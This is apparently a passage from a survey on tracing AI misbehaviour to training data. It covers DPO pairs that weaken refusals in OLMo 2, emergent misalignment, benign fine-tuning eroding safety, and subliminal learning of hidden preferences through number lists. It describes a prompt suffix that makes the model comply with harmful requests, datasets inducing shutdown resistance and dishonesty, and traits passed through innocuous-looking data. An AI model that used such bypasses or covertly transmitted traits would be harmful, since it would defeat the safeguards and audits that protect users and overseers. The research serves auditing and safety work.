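*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) reports the fullest test on a model that people actually use. It studied OLMo 2 7B, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the model's training data and intermediate checkpoints. The last stage of the model's training was DPO on 378,341 preference pairs. For each prompt, the developer sampled answers from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. The highest-graded answer became the chosen one, and another picked at random became the rejected one.

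Xiao and Aranguri represent each pair by a vector, the average activation on the chosen answer minus the average on the rejected one. For a change in behaviour, the vector is the average activation on the new model's answer to a test prompt minus the average on the old model's answer. All the activations come from the model before DPO, so the new weights don't affect the vectors. A pair's score is the cosine similarity between its vector and the vector for the change.

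Without choosing a fault to look for, the researchers randomly sampled real user prompts and preference pairs, computed the similarity of each prompt's change to each pair, and clustered the resulting grid. Several clusters were harmless. After DPO, the model used bold markers about six times as often and gave longer answers to greetings like "Hello", and in both cases the matching pairs rewarded the same habit. In another cluster, the model complied with harmful requests it had refused before DPO. The same kinds of cluster appeared in further random samples, but a person had to judge which were worrying.

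A grid like this could also show which changes the training data doesn't account for, since the prompts that reveal them would match no pair. But the researchers dropped every prompt and pair with no similarity above 0.4 to make the grid readable. An auditor looking for such changes would want to start with the dropped prompts.

The harmful cluster revealed a fault in OLMo 2. The model usually refused harmful requests, but it sometimes complied if the user added an innocuous instruction such as "no more than 50 words". On 120 prompts of this kind, with 100 answers each, it gave harmful answers 7.63% of the time. Before DPO, the rate was close to zero with or without the added instruction. The larger 32-billion-parameter version complied 25% of the time. Standard safety tests would miss the fault because they pose harmful requests without such additions.

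To trace it, Xiao and Aranguri had another model write 8,000 harmful prompts and kept the 150 on which only the DPO model misbehaved, and only with the added instruction. They averaged the 150 change vectors and used the resulting direction to rank the pairs. Adding that direction to the pre-DPO model raised its rate of harmful answers from 0% to 29% on prompts with an added instruction, but had little effect on harmful requests without one.

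Most of the top-ranked pairs had a harmful request, a chosen answer that complied and a rejected answer that refused, similar to the pairs Bhalla and colleagues found in Dolci. In one pair, the user asks for a medieval British insult aimed at someone named Tobi. The chosen answer calls him dumber than a turnip, and the rejected answer refuses.

Xiao and Aranguri then removed the top-ranked pairs, or swapped their chosen and rejected answers, and repeated the DPO training each time. They compared their ranking with a random one, with LESS, and with a language model that rated how much more toxic the chosen answer was than the rejected one. The table gives the share of harmful answers after retraining. With the data unchanged, the share was 7.63%.

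| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Swap 3,000 | Swap 12,000 | Swap 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 7.68% | 5.16% | 4.96% |
| LESS | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 6.71% | 2.57% | 2.51% |
| Toxicity judge | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 6.89% | 4.63% | 3.73% |
| Activation vectors | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 6.38% | 6.33% | 1.66% |

The pairs at the top of these rankings clearly caused much of the fault, since removing them helped and removing random pairs hardly did. It is less clear that the activation method is the best of the three. It leads clearly only when the researchers change 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data. With 3,000 pairs swapped, its lead is within the margin of error. An auditor who wants to identify the examples responsible cares most about the top of the list, and removing the top 3,000 pairs helped least with the activation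 method. LESS and the judge had already halved the rate by then.

The error margins, about half a percentage point, come from resampling the test prompts and don't include variation between training runs. Random removal gave rates from 6.67% to 8.18%, which suggests that runs differ by a percentage point or more. Swapping random labels also lowered the rate, to 4.96%, so part of the improvement to 1.66% doesn't depend on choosing the right pairs.

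Removal left the model's scores for maths and following instructions intact. Swapping 30,000 labels lowered the maths test score by about four points and made the model refuse harmless requests somewhat more often.

Ranking every pair cost about $30 with the activation method, against $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge. The $30 excludes the search for the 150 prompts the method needs. For that search, the researchers sampled 100 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, with and without the added instruction, from two models, and a language model scored all 3.2 million answers. LESS needs the 150 prompts too, but the judge doesn't, so the judge may be cheaper for an auditor who hasn't yet found the fault.

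They also traced the fault to the models that wrote the answers. For each ranking, they removed every pair with an answer from the four models most over-represented among the top 3,000. The best result, 1.17%, came from a variant that scores each pair by its closest match among the 150 vectors. But the four models wrote about a quarter of all the chosen answers, so this method is much less targeted, and they didn't compare it with removing four models picked at random.

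### Which harmful examples matter most

Paulo and colleagues tested whether every example contributes about equally to emergent misalignment when a whole dataset is harmful. They used wrong advice about cars, careers and education, with 5,900 examples of each kind, and mostly one model, OLMo 3 7B. For every version of the data, they trained 12 models with different random seeds, which guards against chance results better than most studies in this literature do. They then asked each model 44 general questions and counted the answers that a language model rated as misaligned.

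Training on all the career advice made about 45% of answers misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples hardly changed this share. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

For comparison, they ranked the same examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and answers. Removing the fifth it rated most harmful did not significantly change the misalignment rate, and removing the least harmful fifth raised it only to about 47%. The harmfulness score missed most of what the influence scores picked up, but only because every example was bad advice. When the researchers mixed good and bad advice half and half, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, and filtering with it changed the misalignment rate about as much as filtering by influence. For a mostly harmless dataset, a harmfulness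 classifier is probably the better place to start, since it is simpler and needs no gradients.

Nobody knows why some bad advice does more damage than the rest. The influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more obviously wrong. One tells a landscaper who wants to become an interior designer to avoid courses and spend six months watching home renovation shows. One of the least influential recommends a beginner's course to an experienced software engineer. These qualities correlated only moderately with influence, and ranking the data by them worked less well than ranking it by influence. Part of the difference is how strongly an example teaches the model to give bad career advice. Models trained on the least influential fifth also gave less of it, slightly under 80% of the time instead of about 95%.

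Which examples are influential also depends on the model. On the career and education data, influence scores from two different models were sometimes negatively correlated, while scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores worked less well than using OLMo's own, so an auditor can't compute influence scores once and reuse them for every model.

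Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients can distinguish the insecure code in the original emergent misalignment experiments from the matched secure code, since surface content can't. They collected harmful answers to general questions from two models trained on the insecure code. They scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure examples by how closely their gradients matched those of the harmful answers. The table gives the AUROC for ranking insecure examples above secure ones, where 0.5 is chance.

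| Model that computes the gradients | After training on insecure code | Before |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.865 | 0.431 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.604 | 0.552 |

The result for the fine-tuned Mistral is striking because the code shares no words with the harmful answers. But the signal is weak or absent before fine-tuning, so an auditor couldn't use it to forecast the change. The fine-tuned models had also trained on the insecure examples but not the secure ones, which alone could make the two sets of gradients differ. Reddy and colleagues didn't retrain any models in this part of the study, so it shows only an association. When they had the Qwen model score the code against Mistral's harmful answers, the score fell to 0.247, meaning the secure code usually ranked higher.

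They did retrain in a second experiment, on Tulu 3. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were closest to those of known unsafe answers, then trained several models and measured how often an automated attack got a harmful answer from them.

| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | Judge's 20% removed | Gradient method's 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
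| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

The gradient method did best on every model, but the comparison puts the judge at a disadvantage. The judge, a language model, scores each example from 0 to 5 for unsafe content, and the researchers broke ties at random. Tulu 3 contains little openly harmful text, so once the judge had removed the clear cases, much of the rest of its 20% was probably chosen at random. It removed 15.4% to 15.6% of the examples in each of three maths collections, about what random selection would remove. On the small Llama model, the judge did best when it removed only 10% of the data, with an attack success rate of 35.0%. The gradient method reached 33.7% at that size, a difference smaller than the errors, and was clearly better only at 20%.

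Some of the examples that the gradient method removed look harmless, such as maths solutions containing Python code that fails with an error. Reddy and colleagues call these patterns suggestive, but they didn't retrain with only those examples removed. One removed example is a plain refusal of an illegal request. It shares its subject with the unsafe answers but teaches the opposite, so its removal looks like another case of the bias towards shared content.

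### Limits of tracing

Besides the training data, the causal test requires the training code and the checkpoint from before the audited training, which few people outside the developer have. Xiao and Aranguri chose OLMo because it is the only recent, competitive open model family with all three released. They later found another fault in OLMo 3, which complied with harmful role-play prompts 39.3% of the time before DPO and 70.0% after. They traced that change to a cluster of preference pairs but didn't retrain the model to confirm it.

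Even the developer can run the test only a limited number of times. Xiao and Aranguri's main comparison required 24 retrained models for a single fault, so they studied only one. They ran each condition once, so they couldn't tell a small effect from chance.

Fine-tuning may also strengthen characters that the model learned from its original training text. Part of the cause then lies in that text, which developers seldom release. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traces features for such characters to documents in an open text collection, used as a substitute for the original. It finds recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency, then fine-tunes models on the retrieved documents to test whether these cause misalignment. A positive result would show that such documents can cause misalignment, but not that the models being studied learned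 from them.

Sometimes no small group of examples is responsible for a change. In Paulo and colleagues' career data, removing the most influential fifth of examples lowered misalignment by only five points, and training on a random 5% produced about as much misalignment as training on the whole set. Almost any few hundred examples were enough to cause the misalignment, so an auditor who retrained the model without a handful of them would see no effect and could wrongly conclude that the data wasn't the cause.

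## Harmless-looking data that changes behaviour in unrelated ways

Fine-tuning can make a model worse even when no example in the training set is harmful. Neither a careful reader nor a harmfulness classifier would flag anything in such a set, whereas anyone who read the bad career advice would have seen that something was wrong with it.

The residual method suits these cases in principle, because the training data doesn't predict the harmful change and the subtraction should leave all of it. But the change shows up only with certain prompts, and for some of these models hardly anyone would think to try them.

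### Ordinary training that weakens refusals

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmless examples can make it more willing to answer harmful requests. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), by other researchers, reports the same effect in three newer open models trained for one pass over Dolly, a public set of everyday instructions and answers. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.30 after this training and two Qwen models scored 0.20 and 0.22, well above their scores before it.

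Dolly may still contain some harmful text, because *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) first removed harmful entries by searching for keywords, which misses harmful text that uses other words. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, is a cleaner test. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B both became substantially less safe after fine-tuning on GSM8K, though the drop was smaller than after training on harmful data.

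Some harmless examples weaken a model's safety more than others, and researchers have identified them in different ways. According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), He and colleagues (2024) chose harmless examples whose activations or gradients resembled those of harmful data, and found that training on them weakened safety. *Benign Samples Matter!* points to outliers, the examples least like the rest of a harmless dataset. *Safety Offset Learning* itself studies harmless prompts that the model at first refuses, paired with harmless answers, and examines when learning to answer them also leads the model to answer harmful requests.

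The medical company's data could easily contain such prompts. For example, a clinician might answer a worried parent's overdose question, which the base model had refused out of caution. An auditor can find these examples without a harm detector by running the base model on the training prompts and listing the ones it refuses.

The effect also depends on the base model. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) fine-tuned several models on GSM8K. Models that had learned safety only during instruction tuning lost widely varying amounts of it, while models whose original training text had included safety material became only marginally easier to attack. Because the fine-tuning data was the same, nobody could have predicted this difference from the data alone.

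Zhang and colleagues suggest that later training may overwrite safety habits from earlier training, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The overwriting seems to be selective. *DataShield* (2026) compared models' activations before and after benign fine-tuning and found that harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separable, but the models had become more inclined to comply. An auditor should therefore look for changes in the features for refusing and complying, because the features for dangerous subjects may not change.

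Whether the auditor sees this depends on the test prompts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fine-tuning the medical chatbot cuts its refusals of harmful requests from 90% to 60%. If only 10 of the auditor's 1,000 test prompts are harmful requests, refusals fall from 0.9% to 0.6% of all answers, and $z$ is about −0.8, too small to stand out. In a separate test of 200 harmful requests, $z$ is about −7.4.

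### Narrow facts that change the model's character

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) describes another kind of harmless-looking data. In each training example, a user correctly works out the greatest common divisor of two numbers and asks whether the answer is right, and the assistant confirms it. In the tests, the user's answer is wrong, and a model that has learned to agree confirms it anyway. The researchers excluded runs in which training didn't produce the intended misbehaviour, so their work doesn't show how often such data makes a model agree with errors.

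All those training examples are true. As with the wrong doses, the extra agreement would be a residual only if the auditor's description didn't mention that the assistant always agrees.

In December 2025, Betley and colleagues, who discovered emergent misalignment, described an effect they call *weird generalization*. They trained models on outdated bird names, and the models sometimes behaved as if it were the nineteenth century.

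Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, reproduced a related case from the same work, using the open model Qwen3-14B. Every training prompt asks for a place related to some number, and every answer is the German name of a formerly German city, such as Danzig. The data contains no nationalist text, but the fine-tuned model brought up German nationalism and Nazi-era history unprompted in other conversations.

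The character account of emergent misalignment offers a possible explanation. Most modern writers call the city Gdańsk, so a text that calls it Danzig is more likely than usual to be old or nationalist. Training on answers that use names like Danzig could therefore strengthen characters of that kind.

Unlike a change in refusals, the German change might appear on any prompt. Kutsyk and Zieliński found signs of "Germanness" in the fine-tuned model's activations even on unrelated instructions, much as Minder and colleagues could identify the subject of narrow training from activations on random web text. But an auditor who saw a list of German cities in the training data would expect features for Germany to rise, and would subtract them. Only a narrower feature, such as one for Nazi-era politics, would remain as a warning.

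### How well people foresee such effects

After releasing Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic found that a dataset of business skills used in its training had made the model more dishonest, according to *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. Someone can also deliberately build a harmful dataset in which no single example looks harmful.

In the same work, researchers at Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, tested how well readers anticipate side effects. They assembled 6,575 small datasets, each of which makes a small Qwen model show one of eight behaviours more often, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. One dataset consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, but the model trained on it answers criticism with repeated apologies.

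In a study of 64 of these datasets, 21 machine learning researchers each read several and guessed which of the eight behaviours a model would show after training on each one. Many datasets produced more than one behaviour, so a random guess had a 50% chance of being right. The researchers were right 63% of the time, and a frontier language model was right 86% of the time.

Neither figure is as good as it looks. Two thirds of the datasets made the model resist shutdown more often, so always predicting an increase would have scored about 67%, more than the participants did. Much of the language model's lead over the participants also came from predicting an increase. When given a list of eight behaviours, the language model picked the one each dataset was meant to produce in 57% of cases, compared with 21% for the participants and 12.5% for random guessing. It does seem to be the better forecaster,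 but a real audit doesn't come with a list of possible behaviours.

Many of the effects are also modest, and some didn't recur when the researchers trained on the same data again. The effects that were hardest to predict carried over to other models less often. When three language models had all identified the behaviour correctly, 84% of the datasets had the same effect on five further models, compared with 53% when all three had missed it.

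### A preference passed on through numbers

In *subliminal learning*, the training text bears no relation at all to the trait that the model learns. Cloud and colleagues first reported it in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the procedure with open models:

1. They told a model, the *teacher*, that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They then had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
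2. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the *student*, on these answers, without the instruction about cats.
4. They asked the student 50 different questions about its preferences, 100 times each, and counted the answers that contained the word "cat".

Student models often came to prefer the same animal as the teacher model, although they were fine-tuned only on numbers. Zhang and colleagues built their chemistry datasets from human answers partly to rule out this effect, since text written by a model might carry that model's traits.

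The result depends heavily on the *system prompt*, the instruction that precedes a conversation. The table shows how often a student of a wolf-loving teacher named wolves, with three different system prompts used in training and in testing. One prompt calls the model Qwen, its real name, another calls it ChatGPT, and the third is empty.

| System prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with an empty prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
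|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

The mismatched figures in each column are close together whatever the training prompt was, so they are probably near the rate at which the original model names wolves under that column's system prompt. If so, the students learned almost nothing that shows up when the prompts differ, although 12.9% and 19.9% look like weak transfer next to the 8.9% that Nief and colleagues give as the rate before fine-tuning. By the same reasoning, training on numbers alone raised the rate in the matched Qwen case from about 1% to 50%.

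The researchers then switched off the student's learned weights at selected positions in the text. Leaving them on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt preserved most of the preference, and switching them off only there left very little of it. In students trained with an empty system prompt, the preference depended on the weights at the standard markers around each turn of the conversation.

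An auditor who asked the model about its favourite animals under the training system prompt would find a very large change that they couldn't explain from a list of numbers. Under another system prompt, the same question might reveal nothing, and few auditors would ask a model trained on number lists about animals.

### What the number prompts show

The change is visible without a question about animals if the auditor looks inside the model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, computed two directions from activations on the number prompts. The teacher's direction is the average difference that the instruction to love an animal makes to the original model. The student's direction is the average difference between the student and the original model, with a neutral system prompt for both:

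$$v_{\text{student}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[h_{\text{student}}(x_i)-h_{\text{base}}(x_i)\big]$$

Over 1,000 training steps, the student's direction turned steadily towards the teacher's. In a control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without a preference, the cosine between the two directions stayed around 0.1. Steering the original model along the student's direction made it express the preference. Resetting the student's activations along that direction to the original model's values removed more than half of the preference.

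A model diff on the training prompts could contain the trait, even though the student's answers to those prompts are only numbers. The auditor would have to read each model's own activations, because feeding both sets of answers to a single reader model, as some methods of describing data do, would show only two sets of numbers. Blank and colleagues knew which direction to compare with, and we don't yet know whether the change would show up in an SAE as a liking for cats.

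### Why teacher and student must start from the same model

Subliminal learning works mainly when the teacher and student come from the same model, and a first-order calculation shows why. Suppose the teacher's weights are $\theta_0+\delta$, where $\theta_0$ is the original model and $\delta$ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let $f(\theta)$ be a model's output scores for some prompt, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of these scores with respect to the weights at $\theta_0$. The teacher's scores are approximately $f(\theta_0)+J\delta$.

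The student starts at $\theta_0$ and takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared distance between its scores and the teacher's. The step is

$$\Delta=\eta\,J^\top J\,\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\cdot\delta=\eta\,\|J\delta\|^2\ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change $\delta$, whatever the prompt is about. If the teacher got its trait from one small gradient step on some loss, $\delta$ points in the direction that lowers that loss fastest, so to first order the student's step can't raise the loss and usually lowers it.

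Suppose a model has two weights, and the teacher's trait comes from an increase of 0.1 in the first. The model's score for some number rises by 3 per unit of the first weight and by 1 per unit of the second, so the teacher's score is 0.3 higher than that of a student with the teacher's original weights. Training the student to match the teacher's score changes its first weight by $0.9\eta$ and its second by $0.3\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The student therefore moves mostly in the direction of the trait, although it was trained only on a number. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$ (the sensitivity of its scores to its weights), and the gap between its scores and the teacher's depends on much more than $\delta$ (the change in the teacher's weights), so the argument no longer applies.

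The calculation gives the direction of the step but not its size. It also describes plain gradient descent, which Blank and colleagues found failed to pass on the trait. A small fraction of the weights had very large gradients, which outweighed the small, consistent push towards the teacher's direction. Training with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately, did pass on the trait.

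Blank and colleagues offer a complementary explanation for why the signal stays within one model. An instruction to love cats acts much like adding a fixed direction to the model's activations. The direction has recognisable effects, such as talk of cats, and effects peculiar to the model, such as slightly different odds for certain digits. The filter removes the recognisable effects but leaves the peculiar ones, which another copy of the same model can reproduce by learning the direction. When the researchers steered a Qwen model and an OLMo model, each with its own directions for the same traits, the OLMo directions made Qwen's number lists harder to predict.

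### Replications and failures

Researchers now agree that the effect is real, but it is much less dependable than the first reports suggest. Its strength depends on the settings for LoRA, which adds to each weight matrix a product of two thin matrices. The *rank*, which is the width of these thin matrices, limits how complex the change can be. Nief and colleagues found that a preference for cats passed on best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins never passed on at all. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights.

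Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found that subliminal learning was typically absent under full fine-tuning. Low-rank training and explicit penalties on change made it stronger, although the researchers had expected restricting how far a model can change to limit it. More data also made it stronger. Companies that sell fine-tuning often use LoRA, a low-rank method, so the effect's absence under full fine-tuning doesn't reassure their auditors.

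Results also vary between models and traits. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), a teacher with a system prompt passed on its preference in only one of four models, and a more complex bias, the belief that AI is superior to humans, didn't transfer at all. Africa and Mani meant to include subliminal learning in their study of misbehaving models but dropped it because they couldn't induce it reliably across models and datasets. Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1, whereas *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports one in a Gemma model and a Llama model.

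Even when the training recipe stays the same, the outcome depends on chance. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, the random seed used to generate the numbers affected the outcome much more than the training seed did. One set of number lists could therefore give a student model a preference for eagles, while another set with an identical description leaves the model unchanged.

The measurements are also rough. A count of answers containing "wolf" includes "wolverine", which students of wolf-loving teachers often named. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) raises a more serious doubt about the standard test, which only uses teachers that like the animal. The test therefore can't show whether the student has acquired the liking or just a tendency to mention the animal.

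Where the effect occurs, the signal seems to be spread widely through the model. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), student models were trained to match the internal state of a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats, using randomly chosen dimensions of that state. Students that matched 500 or more dimensions named cats about as often as the teacher, and the preference largely disappeared only when they matched a single dimension.

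### Measuring the data through the model

An auditor can't find the trait by reading the number lists, but can test for it with the original model. When Blank and colleagues steered that model along the direction for a trait, it usually predicted the lists better. OpenAI's researchers ran much the same test with the toxic persona feature. The test needs no fine-tuned model, so an auditor could in principle try every feature in an SAE. Comparing the results with those for number lists from a teacher without a preference would show which features improve predictions for any list. Blank and colleagues tested only directions for traits that they had put in the data themselves.

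Steering the original model can also help narrow the search. Across 16 animals, students mostly learned to prefer those that steering could make the original model prefer, with a correlation of 0.75. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, steering had no effect, and no student learned the preference.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* found that, for number lists from a steered teacher, the original model's average gradients correlated with the hidden bias but its activations did not. SAE features are computed from activations, so a prediction based on them would probably be close to zero for the trait, leaving the whole change in the residuals. A prediction based on gradients might detect the change in advance. However, Wang, Xu and colleagues did predict some hidden preferences from average activations, though not reliably.

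Several groups are trying to get a description of the trait in words from the model or its weights. Researchers have recovered a teacher's trait from its data by optimising a prompt, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) pursues a similar idea. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* reads the trait from the student's weight changes by comparing them with directions for words in the original model, so its method doesn't need the training data.

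Kutsyk and Zieliński instead train the fine-tuned model to describe itself. They compute the direction that separates its activations on the training prompts from its activations on ordinary prompts. They then train a small set of added weights that keeps this direction active while the model answers general questions, such as whether it responds in any unusual way. An extra term in the loss keeps the answers in plain English, because otherwise the model tends to perform the behaviour instead of describing it.

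The method was tested on seven models with hidden behaviours and one without, and each model was asked 100 questions, five times each. On average, at least one of the five answers described the right behaviour for 66% of the questions, compared with 39% for an earlier method that trains a single reporter for all models. In one model, which was learning to switch to French after a trigger, answers describing this behaviour were rare until the model had learned it. This suggests that the answers reflect what the model has learned, not just what its training data contains.

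An auditor would find these reports hard to use, because about 29% of all the answers confidently named a behaviour the model didn't have, and someone who doesn't know the right answer can't tell those from the true ones. The German cities were the hardest case, with only 13 of 500 answers naming the broader turn to German nationalism and history. Human raters who checked a sample of such broad reports across the models accepted only about 30%. Kutsyk and Zieliński didn't test the method on number lists.
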